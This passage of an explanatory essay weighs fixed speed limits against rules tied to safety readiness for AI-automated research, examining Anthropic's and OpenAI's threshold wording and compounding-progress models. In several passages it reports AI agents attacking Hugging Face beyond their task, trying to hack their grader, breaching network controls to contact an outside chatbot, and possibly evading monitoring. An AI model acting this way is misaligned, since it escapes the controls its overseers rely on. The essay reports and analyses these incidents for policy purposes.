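# Should AI research thresholds measure raw speed or speed relative to safety readiness?

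## Three ways to draw a line on AI-driven research

The companies that build the most capable AI systems increasingly use those systems to help build the next ones. If this makes AI research much faster, models with dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has worked out how to control them, how to prevent their theft or what laws should apply to them. Some of these companies have therefore set thresholds for how much research can accelerate before they need stronger precautions. They mostly define the threshold as a plain speed, such as twice the earlier rate of progress, but they usually justify it by saying that capabilities may advance faster than the work that makes them safe. A threshold based on speed alone and one based on speed relative to that work can be reached at quite different times, so it matters which one a company chooses.

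### Safety frameworks

A developer draws such lines in its safety framework, a public policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes these policies as commitments to evaluate and mitigate severe risks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, voluntarily adopted its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), much of which is based on a table that pairs capability thresholds with safeguards. For example, once a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon, Anthropic commits to maintaining filters against dangerous requests and security controls around the model. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to improve itself. It sets two levels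 of danger in each area: a model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the "Critical" level needs them during development as well.

A weapons threshold describes harm that somebody could do with a model, whereas faster AI research hurts nobody by itself. Anthropic has a threshold for it because acceleration could very quickly bring on all the other dangers in its table, and OpenAI has one because it expects rapid acceleration to be hard to track. The research threshold is therefore meant to give a company time to prepare for its other thresholds.

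### How AI research can feed on itself

AI research and development (R&D) automation is the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produces better AI systems, and it comes in degrees. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) described systems that wrote code, analysed research papers and generated training data but struggled with longer and vaguer tasks. It also described systems that might come next, which would choose the research question, design and run the experiment, and refine the result without human help. By September 2026 Claude was writing more than 90 percent of the code contributions at Anthropic, according to Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026).

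Figures like that are easy to misread, because more code does not bring proportionally more progress. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's developers produced on average eight times as much code as before coding agents came in, but the company said that number almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. When Anthropic surveyed 130 employees that March, their median estimate was a fourfold gain in output, and the company thought even that was a little high. Even an accurate productivity figure would not measure progress, because doubling what goes into research need not double the rate at which AI improves, as Anthropic points out in its policy.

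In Eth and Davidson's account, AI progress comes from more computing power and better software. Their definition of software covers everything apart from the hardware, such as training methods, data and the structure of the model. Suppose an AI system finds a more efficient training method. The developer uses it to train a better model on the same chips. That model is better at research, or the developer can run more copies of it at once, so the next improvement arrives sooner. This feedback loop could be quick because it doesn't require building a chip factory.

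It is much less clear whether each turn of the loop takes less time than the last. Researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so later ones take more effort. A fixed stock of chips can run only so many experiments at once, and training a new model can take months. Eth and Davidson use a simple economic model to weigh the rising difficulty of discoveries against the loop's feedback. In their model, the outcome depends on whether doubling research effort produces more or less than one doubling of software efficiency. If it produces more, each gain in software supplies more than enough extra research effort to produce the next gain, and progress keeps accelerating even on the same hardware. If it produces less, the loop gradually weakens.

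Eth and Davidson concluded from past data that it probably yields more, and that there are plausible ways around the limits on experiments and training time. But they used the number of human researchers as a stand-in for research effort, and their data come from years when computing power was also growing fast. Applying the result to automated researchers on a fixed stock of chips is a large extrapolation, and they claim only that an explosion is plausible. METR notes in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* that some economic models predict many years of progress at the current rate within months. A much weaker feedback loop would be enough to cross the thresholds companies have set, since partial automation might double the speed of research without runaway acceleration.

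### Measuring the speed

A rule about speed could measure growth in effective compute, which is the amount of computation used to train a model multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency (how much a developer gets out of each unit of computation). For example, if in a normal year a developer uses three times as much computation as the year before and its algorithms become three times as efficient, its effective compute grows ninefold.

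Anthropic uses these numbers to explain what "double the rate of progress" means. It means 81-fold growth in a year, not eighteenfold, because growth compounds and two normal years give 9 × 9. In general, if effective compute grows by a factor *g* in a normal year, progress at *k* times the normal speed means growth by *g* to the power *k*. Three times the normal speed would be 9³, or 729-fold growth in a year.

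A threshold could also be based on models' test performance. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, combines many test results into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates a "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete.

Any of these measures also needs a baseline rate of past progress, and the choice of baseline greatly affects when a company crosses its line. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's index began to climb about 90 percent faster in April 2024. Epoch connects the change with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and with a shift towards training by trial and reward. Neither requires AI to do the research, yet a company that had drawn its line at twice the speed of the previous two years would have come close to crossing it. A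 company that took the faster period after April 2024 as its baseline would cross a line at double that speed only when progress reached about 3.8 times the older speed (2 × 1.9).

The measured speed of AI progress also depends on the test. Progress on METR's time horizon accelerated by 40 percent in 2024, less than half the acceleration Epoch AI found on its own index. Epoch adds in *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* that progress on tasks whose answers are hard to check may not have sped up as much as the headline numbers suggest. So even raw speed, which seems like the easy quantity to measure in this debate, is open to some dispute.

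### Safety readiness and the safety lead

Comparing speed with safety requires a second quantity, safety readiness, which is the highest capability level for which alignment methods, security and governance are all adequate. Alignment methods are the techniques that make an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Security is protection against theft and sabotage, including by the company's own staff. Governance is the laws and institutions that determine who may do what with the technology. The weakest of the three sets the level of readiness. If alignment methods would suffice for systems far beyond today's but a capable intelligence service could steal the model, readiness extends only to the capability level for which security is adequate.

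The safety lead is safety readiness minus current capability. A positive lead means safeguards are adequate for systems more capable than any that exist yet. A lead of zero means they are just adequate for current systems. A negative lead means current systems are already more capable than the safeguards can handle.

### The three rules

A developer crosses an absolute-speed threshold when AI progress reaches a set multiple of a past rate, whatever the state of safety work. It crosses a relative-speed threshold when capabilities advance faster than safety readiness does. A safeguard gate, also called an if-then commitment, bars a developer from going past a capability level until named safeguards for that level are in place.

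Let *C* be capability, *R* readiness and *L* = *R* − *C* the lead. Let *b* be the baseline rate and *k* the multiple in the rule.

- The absolute-speed threshold fires when d*C*/d*t* ≥ *k* × *b*.
- The relative-speed threshold fires when d*C*/d*t* > d*R*/d*t*, which is the same as saying that *L* is shrinking.
- The safeguard gate stops work when *C* reaches *R*, that is, when *L* = 0.

The absolute and relative thresholds concern rates, while the gate concerns a level. For a household, the absolute threshold is like spending doubling, the relative threshold is like spending exceeding income, and the gate is like the bank account being empty. Any of these can happen without the others. Someone who earns well can double their spending and still save, and someone with large savings can spend more than they earn for years before the account is empty.

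Actual policies mix these elements. OpenAI defines its highest level for self-improving AI by an absolute speed (one version is progress five times as fast as in 2024). Its reason is relative, because it worries that oversight may no longer keep up. It also sets a gate by requiring a halt until it has specified adequate safeguards.

### A worked example

One unit is the progress AI makes in one baseline year. Readiness starts with a lead of one unit over capability, and the speed rule triggers at twice the baseline rate. Capability and readiness each advance at a constant speed. These units are only illustrative. Effective compute and test scores roughly measure capability, but no one has a scale for readiness, let alone one that would allow subtracting capability from readiness.

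| Case | Capability (units a year) | Readiness (units a year) | Speed rule (2×) | Relative rule | Safeguard gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | Never fires | Fires at once | Stops work after two years |
| B | 2 | 2 | Fires at once | Never fires | Never stops work |
| C | 3 | 2 | Fires at once | Fires at once | Stops work after one year |

In Case A, AI improves at its usual pace, but safety work moves only half as fast, so readiness's lead over capability shrinks by half a unit a year. After two years both stand at 2, and the gate closes. A company that watches only for acceleration would see no cause for concern, because the usual pace was already too fast for safety work to keep up.

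Case B is the difficult case for the relative rule. Capability and readiness both advance at twice the baseline speed, so the lead stays at one unit indefinitely and only the speed rule fires. But the same lead now leaves less time to respond to a problem. Suppose a company discovers that a safeguard it relied on does not work, and safety work stalls while it looks for another. Capability would use up the lead in six months, instead of twelve at the baseline speed. Whether the lost time matters depends on how much of the response speeds up along with the research, since some parts, such as legislation, still have to happen in calendar time.

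Case C triggers both rate rules on the first day. Capability grows one unit a year faster than readiness, so the gate stops work after a year, when both reach 3. If safety work stalled at the start, readiness would stay ahead for only four months.

It is also odd that the relative rule does not depend on the size of the lead. If Case A starts with a lead of ten units, the rule still fires at once, though the gate would not close for twenty years. The rule never fires if Case B starts with a lead of minus one, where the systems are already beyond what the safeguards can handle, because the gap is not widening.

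Assuming constant speeds also makes the rules look slightly better than they are, since a feedback loop would make capability accelerate. If the speed of capability in Case A starts at 1 but doubles every year, while readiness still moves at 0.5, the speed rule fires after exactly one year, when capability is advancing at two units a year. The gate closes about two weeks later, which is all the time a company would have if it waited for the doubling before starting to prepare. The relative rule would have fired on the first day. Other numbers would give other intervals, but a speed rule gives useful warning only if enough of the lead remains when it fires.

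### Why the choice became practical in 2026

These distinctions were theoretical while no developer was close to a doubling. On 5 November 2026 METR published an eleven-week investigation of Anthropic's research, which The Indian Express summarised in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Test scores for Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. A threshold of exactly 2 falls near the middle of that interval. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that five days later Anthropic told investors it had met its own doubling threshold, based on what it expects from future models. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up,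 according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His concern was speed relative to safety readiness.

Some people defend a fixed limit on the speed of AI research. Others would compare that speed with the progress of safety work, and a third group would set speed aside and tie each level of capability to the safeguards it requires. Outside these three groups, some people want to ban the automation of AI research outright, and some think research speed is the wrong thing to worry about. Much of the disagreement is about unsettled factual questions: whether anyone can measure readiness, whether automation helps safety work as much as it helps capability work, and whether speed is dangerous even when safety keeps up. The rest is about whether the readiness that counts is the leading developer's or that of everyone affected by what it builds.

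## The case for a fixed limit on research speed

The argument for a fixed speed limit is mostly about who does the judging, so someone can favour one without believing that speed is the real danger. A developer that decides for itself whether its safeguards are good enough has strong commercial reasons to say yes. A fixed limit is instead measured against the speed of AI progress in some past period, which a developer can't change by being optimistic about next year's safety research. How far this helps depends on the wording of the rules, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules differ by more than you would expect from their headline numbers (double the old speed and five times the old speed).

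Neither company promises to stay below its threshold. Crossing it calls for stronger safeguards at Anthropic and a halt at OpenAI until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

### What the two companies wrote

Version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 8 July 2026. Under it, Anthropic can cross its research threshold in two ways. One is for its models to become able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has three conditions:

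- Anthropic observes or expects double the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities. It compares this with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and also with the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- Automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or general gains in productivity.
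- Even greater acceleration seems likely if the trend continues.

OpenAI's rule dates from April 2025 and has two levels. A model reaches the "High" level when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. The "Critical" level can be reached either by an AI agent that does research better than human scientists, or by a "generational" improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace kept up for several months. OpenAI's example of a generational improvement is the step between its reasoning models o1 and o3, which would take four weeks at the threshold speed. OpenAI calls the agent a leading indicator and the speed a lagging one, since a company can confirm a speed only after the progress has happened.

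### How Anthropic's wording changed

Anthropic added its first threshold for AI research in October 2024. In March 2025 it split that threshold in two, and version 2.2, from May 2025, kept both. A model would reach the lower threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate "effective scaling".

The lower, entry-level line proved hard to apply. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it. But ruling that out was becoming harder, as Anthropic (2026) noted in its log of policy updates, and took more subjective judgement than the company liked. Two weeks later it rewrote the whole policy as version 3.0, dropping the entry-level line and drawing a single line at the point where a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one.

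That sentence could refer to AI capabilities improving twice as fast or to researchers becoming twice as productive. In April, Anthropic said it had meant the first. The distinction mattered because, on the second reading, the company might already have passed the threshold. In March, its employees' median estimate was that AI had raised their output fourfold.

The April text, version 3.1, also changed the baseline from the rate of progress in 2018–2024 to the rate Anthropic would expect without significant contributions from AI. The old baseline was based on past progress, though how to measure it was open to dispute, while the new one is an estimate of a hypothetical rate. In its update log, Anthropic describes the April edits as leaving the substance much as it was, but in the policy's own changelog it acknowledges "some substantive changes".

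The estimate caused trouble because it could count AI progress that had not visibly sped up. Suppose a chip shortage would halve the usual pace of progress, but AI tools bring it back to normal. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without the tools, but no faster than before the shortage. In July Anthropic decided that a case like this should not count, because the two effects might keep cancelling each other, so it added the comparison with the fastest rate actually seen. It also tightened the last condition, which in version 3.1 required only that further acceleration *could* follow. In version 3.4, further acceleration must seem likely. Anthropic said it wanted to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement and conceded that this had been difficult to pin down.

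| Rule | Speed | Compared with | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | Two years' progress in one | Progress in 2018–2024 | A model could produce the speed-up |
| Anthropic 3.1, April 2026 | Double | The expected rate without significant AI help | Plausibly a substantial cause; more acceleration could follow |
| Anthropic 3.4, July 2026 | Double | That rate, and the fastest sustained rate seen without such help | Plausibly a substantial cause; more acceleration seems likely |
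| OpenAI version 2, April 2025 | Five times, for several months | Equivalent progress in 2024 | The model causes the improvement |

The July change probably raised the threshold. If Anthropic treats the faster stretch that Epoch AI found from April 2024 as its fastest rate without AI help, the threshold is about 3.8 times the speed of the preceding years. The threshold depends heavily on whether AI's contribution in 2024 and 2025 was "significant", which is for the company to judge.

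### How much faster algorithms must improve

In Anthropic's illustration, doubling the rate of progress turns a ninefold yearly gain in effective compute into an 81-fold one. Automated researchers cannot do much to hurry the construction of chip factories and data centres, so suppose computing power still grows at its usual threefold rate. Algorithms then have to supply the rest:

81 ÷ 3 = 27

To double the overall speed of AI progress, AI has to triple the speed of algorithmic progress, which is the part it can affect. Algorithms must therefore become 27 times as efficient in a year instead of three times, the equivalent of three normal years of progress (3 × 3 × 3).

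The speedup in algorithms needed to double the pace of overall progress depends on how much of normal progress comes from chips. Let *s* be the share of normal progress that comes from computing power, measured on a logarithmic scale. If chips arrive at their usual rate, algorithms must improve at (*k* − *s*) ÷ (1 − *s*) times their normal speed for overall progress to run at *k* times its normal speed. In Anthropic's example, *s* is one half, so algorithms must improve at three times their normal speed to double the pace of overall progress. If *s* is two thirds, they must improve at four times their normal speed. A company that relies more on buying chips can therefore automate more of its research before its overall pace doubles.

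A company could also reach 81-fold growth without help from AI, by increasing its computing power 27-fold in a year while algorithms improve at their usual rate. Anthropic's condition about the cause of the doubling is meant to exclude this case. But with that condition, measuring speed is not enough to determine whether the company has crossed the line.

### Why OpenAI's five is not two and a half times Anthropic's two

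The same formula can't be applied to OpenAI's number, because OpenAI counts something else. If it could, five times the normal speed would mean that effective compute grew by 9 to the power 5, or about 59,000-fold, in a year, and algorithms would have to improve nine times as fast as usual.

The threshold measures the time between one generation of models and the next. If a generation takes four weeks at five times the 2024 speed, it took about 20 weeks in 2024, so the threshold marks a rise from roughly two and a half generations a year to 13. A generational improvement describes how much better a new model is. It can be larger or smaller than the increase in effective compute would suggest, because effective compute describes only what goes into the model. OpenAI noted in 2025 that advances in reasoning could produce new abilities with less training than earlier methods needed. A step like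 the one from o1 to o3 might therefore bring a large improvement in results with only a modest increase in effective compute.

The baseline year differs as well. Most of 2024 came after Epoch AI's index sped up, so five times the 2024 speed could be more than nine times the speed of the preceding years. OpenAI also gives only an example of a generation, with no test score to show whether a new model is a full generation ahead or half of one. Because the company names its own models, it has considerable room to decide what counts as a generation.

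### A baseline that safety claims cannot move

The alternative to a speed rule requires someone to judge whether safeguards are good enough. Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's view of good risk assessment may be very different from another's. It would like third parties to decide which arguments for safety are adequate, but for now its chief executive and its responsible scaling officer make the final decision on its risk reports, under commercial pressure. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the company paused the training of its most capable models in September 2026 "at a real competitive cost".

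A fixed baseline removes one of the easiest ways to give in to that pressure, because a company can't justify faster research by claiming that its safety measures have also improved. Suppose a company discovers that its research has doubled in speed. Under a rule that measures speed relative to safety readiness, it can reply that its new monitoring system is also twice as good. Nobody outside can easily prove otherwise, and its own staff may sincerely believe it.

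Outsiders can also check part of a speed rule themselves. Epoch AI and METR estimate the pace of progress from models' performance, which doesn't require a theory of alignment. More data may become available, because OpenAI has decided to publish how its models' perplexity improves over time. Perplexity measures how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI wants to use it to set capability levels, but the same data would show how fast capability is rising.

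The check is only partial. Outsiders see mostly the models that a company releases, and the company may keep its best models for research to itself. They also have trouble seeing why progress sped up. METR attributed most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI only after an eleven-week investigation of the company's research. Anthropic's rule also covers a doubling that the company only expects, and the company told investors in November that it had met the threshold on that basis. Using a forecast means the rule can apply before the acceleration has happened, but a forecast is much harder for outsiders to verify than a measurement.

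A bigger weakness is that a company can rewrite the rule. No safety claim can change what happened between 2018 and 2024, but Anthropic stopped using those years as its baseline five weeks after it introduced them. It wrote three versions of its doubling rule in less than five months. The reasons it gave are sensible, it published every change, and the stricter July wording did not stop it from declaring the threshold met. Still, Anthropic can change the text again with only its own board's approval, in consultation with its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The case for a fixed baseline is much stronger if someone other than the developer controls it.

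### Warning time when progress compounds

An early limit matters most if each improvement makes the next one arrive sooner. Eth and Davidson's model of this feedback loop gives a sense of how much. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and each time total research effort to date doubles, software efficiency doubles twice (a number chosen for convenience, not an estimate). Once software is four times as efficient, the same chips supply four times as much research effort, but discoveries have become twice as hard to make, so progress is twice as fast. The next fourfold gain takes half as long and doubles the speed again.

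Each doubling of speed takes half the time of the one before, so all of them together fit into a finite period. Call that period *T*, starting when progress is at its normal speed *b*. After a time *t* the speed is

*v*(*t*) = *b* × *T* ÷ (*T* − *t*)

and it reaches *k* times normal when *T* ÷ *k* is left. A rule set at double the normal speed fires with half the period remaining. A rule set at five times fires with a fifth remaining. This holds whether a doubling of effort brings two doublings of software or only slightly more than one; the returns affect how long *T* is.

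If algorithms start out improving threefold a year, as in Anthropic's illustration, *T* is about 22 months. The doubling rule would be triggered about 11 months before the end, and the fivefold rule a little over four months before it. OpenAI also requires the fivefold speed to last for several months. If "several" means three, about six weeks would be left when OpenAI could say it had crossed its threshold.

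No real research programme would reach the infinite speed that the formula gives at time *T*. Limits on experiments and training time would slow it down sooner, and nobody knows how much sooner, so the calendar dates are unreliable. Even so, under compounding, a limit set at a higher multiple leaves much less warning time.

Measuring overall progress costs some warning as well. Because computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, software in Anthropic's example has to reach triple speed before overall progress doubles. By then only a third of the period is left, or about seven months. (This ignores the additional research that the new chips would make possible, which would shorten the period further.)

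All of this assumes that the loop strengthens. If it weakens instead, AI tools might double the speed of research only for a while, but a plain speed rule would still be triggered. Anthropic's requirement that further acceleration seem likely would prevent that false alarm, but to apply it the company has to take a position on the returns to research effort. Because the evidence on those returns is weak, a company that wants to carry on could justify doing so with an optimistic forecast that the acceleration will fade, without having to claim that its safeguards are strong.

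### How late OpenAI's trigger fires

Critics of OpenAI's fivefold rule object that it would trigger only after about three years' worth of progress. They take the rule's "several months" to mean six and assume that research jumps overnight to five times its 2024 speed. Six months at that speed is two and a half years' worth of progress, which they round up to three. If "several" means three months, the figure is only 15 months.

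The overnight jump is a generous assumption, though. In the compounding example, software makes about 2.9 normal years of progress while its speed climbs from normal to fivefold, before the several months begin. Another three to six months at a constant fivefold speed would bring the total to between four and five and a half years. A doubling rule would have been triggered after about 1.3 years' worth of progress. The critics' exact figure depends on how many months "several" means, but they are right that the trigger comes late, and they may be understating how late.

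OpenAI has some answers to this objection. It labels the speed criterion as lagging, and the other criterion for the Critical level, a superhuman research agent, could be met first. That helps only a little, because a company with such an agent would already have a system that outperforms its best scientists. The High level is a better answer, because by that point OpenAI intends to have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security that the Critical level will require. But reaching the High level does not halt development, so the objection to the timing of the halt still stands.

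OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026 did not depend on the fivefold rule. It paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it did so because its models had intruded into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and because early evidence suggested that its next model might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI added that rapid progress in its internal research had made the work more urgent, but it did not tie the slowdown to any particular multiple.

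The fivefold rule may not last. OpenAI is rewriting the Preparedness Framework, which mostly dates from 2023, because its models are approaching or reaching the framework's Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company's other publications put more weight on what a model can do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, sorts the risk of losing control of a model into three tiers, none of which includes a speed multiple. A model reaches the top tier when it surpasses the most expert humans at most complex projects, works alone for long periods and can evade monitoring. The industry-wide limits that OpenAI proposed on 30 November 2026 also concern capability, specifically how far AI may surpass humans, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on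 superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

### Speed as a stand-in for time to respond

The reasons both companies give for their speed rules are about having enough time to deal with the risks. Anthropic worries that automated research could make all the other threats in its policy "develop very quickly". A threat that develops quickly is worse than one that develops slowly only if the people who have to deal with it need time. When Anthropic introduced its first research threshold in 2024, it said that advances in AI might outpace its ability to evaluate and address the risks. OpenAI similarly worries that oversight may not keep up.

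Safety depends partly on how much research happens in a given amount of calendar time. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training got through a gap in its network controls and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the work. The company then spent until 1 October finding the cause and adding new barriers, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If research were moving at five times the normal speed, those eleven days would contain almost eight weeks' worth of progress. OpenAI avoided this problem by halting the training and evaluation of its most capable models while it investigated, but a company that kept training would not have had that protection.

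This gives a way to work out what a speed limit ought to be. Let *L* be the safety lead, as before, and let *τ* be the calendar time a company needs to repair a failed safeguard. If safety work stalls during the repair, capability uses up the lead in a time *L* ÷ *v*. The company finishes in time as long as

*v* ≤ *L* ÷ *τ*

With a lead of one normal year's progress and a repair time of six months, the limit is double the normal speed. If the lead is only six months' worth of progress, the limit is the normal speed itself. Anthropic's policy uses a factor of two and OpenAI's table of thresholds uses a factor of five, but neither document includes a calculation like this to support its number. Both numbers are conventions that could be about right or badly wrong, depending on the size of the lead.

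Speed limits on roads are the same kind of convention. A safe driving speed depends on the car's brakes, the road surface and visibility, but authorities post one number because drivers tend to overrate their brakes and nobody can inspect every car on every trip. A fixed limit on research speed makes most sense under similar conditions, when nobody can measure the safety lead well and the developer would otherwise estimate it. The case for it is weakest when there is good evidence that the lead is already small, because a company could stay well under double speed and still run out of time.

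## The case for comparing research speed with safety progress

On this view, fast research is dangerous when capabilities advance beyond what safety measures can handle, so a speed that is safe at one company can be reckless at another. A threshold set at double the usual rate of progress would flag a company that doubled its speed, even if its safety measures were already sufficient for the next three years of progress at the usual rate. It would not flag a company moving at the usual rate whose safety measures were sufficient for only one more month.

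### Getting the protection first

The idea began as advice about technology in general. In a 2002 paper on threats to humanity's survival, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that people probably can't stop a technology with large commercial potential, but they can influence how soon it arrives and what arrives before it. He recommended "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. In biology, that meant prioritising vaccines, sensors and protective equipment over anything that would help make weapons. He considered advances broadly neutral for security if they helped attack and defence equally.

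Bostrom applied the principle to AI in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He thought faster progress in computer hardware was probably bad, because it would bring powerful AI sooner and leave less time to work out how to control it. He also conjectured that humanity will eventually obtain every important capability that technology can provide, unless research effectively stops. If so, delaying a dangerous technology won't prevent it, but can still allow time to develop protections against it first.

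Following this advice requires knowing in advance which technologies will protect people and which will harm them. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* mentions one form of this difficulty, the Collingridge dilemma, in which the effects of a technology are often hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. The same research can also do both. Training models on human ratings began partly as alignment work, but it also helped turn language models into products that millions of people wanted to use.

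Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues took up these problems in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). They distinguished between technologies that make a risky technology safer, technologies that defend against it, and substitutes that offer similar benefits at lower risk, such as low-emission energy. They accepted that the approach works only where people can foresee a technology's effects and influence its timing, but argued that both are sometimes possible, even after a harmful technology has begun to spread. Their claim is more modest than Bostrom's and easier to defend.

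Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, put more weight on speeding up protective technologies. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he called for "defensive acceleration", which means building technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, such as better cybersecurity and protection against pandemics. He favored this approach partly because it doesn't need a central authority to decide who may build what. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) proposed something similar, a "resilience ecosystem" like the software, standards and emergency teams that grew up around internet security.

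But better defences don't slow the attacker down, and a highly capable AI system might get past any defences people build. Buterin partly accepted this in a follow-up essay in January 2025, writing that if powerful AI is close, people also have to slow down the harmful side. One option he discussed was a way to cut the world's available computing power by at least 90 percent for a year or two.

### Amodei's argument for pacing

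In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that capability gains should come slowly enough that "risk prevention has time to keep up". He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, going after targets unrelated to their task and trying to hack the program that graded them. The attack did little economic damage, but Amodei thought a more capable swarm with the same faults could have been catastrophic. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

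This argument doesn't depend on any particular research speed. In his example, alignment stays as poor as it was in July while abilities grow. Faster research makes this worse because it leaves less time to improve alignment. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reached a similar judgement in a statement quoted in *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026). He said no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

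People have proposed slowing AI down since at least 2023. Amodei thinks the idea made little sense then, because it was unclear how anyone would use the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can do both, so researchers can learn from them how alignment fails. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the time for alignment, testing, more careful operations inside the companies, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. It would also give the public more time to decide how society should use the technology,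 which matters because, as he pointed out in June, Congress can take several years to act.

The closer a company is to the critical level when it starts slowing down, the more it has to slow down to gain a year. Suppose the critical level is two years away at the normal speed of research, but research is running at double speed, so the company will reach it in one year. Returning to normal speed gains one year, and gaining two years requires slowing to two thirds of normal speed. If the critical level is only one year away at normal speed, and so six months away at double speed, gaining one year requires slowing to two thirds of normal speed, and gaining two years requires slowing to 40 percent.

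Some critics think a year or two is far too little. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that making the risk very small would probably take many years of slower progress. Lifland doubts that researchers are close to knowing how to align superintelligent systems with high confidence, even with AI's help. He and Amodei disagree about how far behind alignment is, but both judge the pace of capabilities by the state of alignment.

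In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) argues that slowing down is no substitute for stopping. He compares the industry to a car in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where braking from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour won't save a driver who has no idea where the edge is. Slowing down does help if the driver can use the extra time to locate the edge, and Amodei's confidence rests on the belief that current models make this possible. Nobody has shown that a year or two of study would be enough.

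Amodei's comparison with bacteria also points to a problem with requiring a large safety lead. If researchers can learn to align powerful systems only by studying systems that are nearly as powerful, safety readiness can't get far ahead of capability. A rule requiring a lead of five normal years might then be impossible to satisfy, and so amount to a ban.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, about six weeks before Amodei's essay, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The letter, reproduced in full in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, warns of a real risk that automated research will push capabilities beyond people's ability to understand or control them. Society may therefore need the option of more time to address new risks, develop security measures and strengthen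 oversight. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and the tools for slowing everyone down together do not exist yet. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

The letter had 1,134 signatures at its launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*, and Willison later gave the number as 1,324. The signers include Amodei, Pachocki, Shengjia Zhao, who is Meta's chief scientist, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* also names Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. thezvi reproduces a count from the first evening, which found 546 signatures from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google and DeepMind. Those were roughly 10, 3 and 2 percent of the people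 who listed these companies as their employers on LinkedIn.

The letter asks only for the means to slow down later, so signing it committed nobody to slowing down. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that the company helped shape the wording. The signatures are therefore good evidence that many insiders are worried, but weaker evidence that their companies would accept a costly limit. IFP, a Washington think tank, examined the letter's argument and found empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research. It said researchers know less about how much such automation would accelerate capabilities and what risks it would bring, but it still thought some preparation was justified.

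Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligent AI, thought the letter was too mild. He doubts that security measures or oversight could restrain a superintelligent system that improves itself. If he is right, those measures can raise readiness only to a certain level, and spending more time on them after that would achieve little.

### Three ways to write the rule

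The letter doesn't say when the slowing should start. Let *v* be the speed of capability and *r* the speed of readiness, both in normal years' progress per year, and let *L* be the safety lead. A relative rule could then take any of these forms:

- **Ratio of speeds:** *v* ÷ *r* must not exceed 1.
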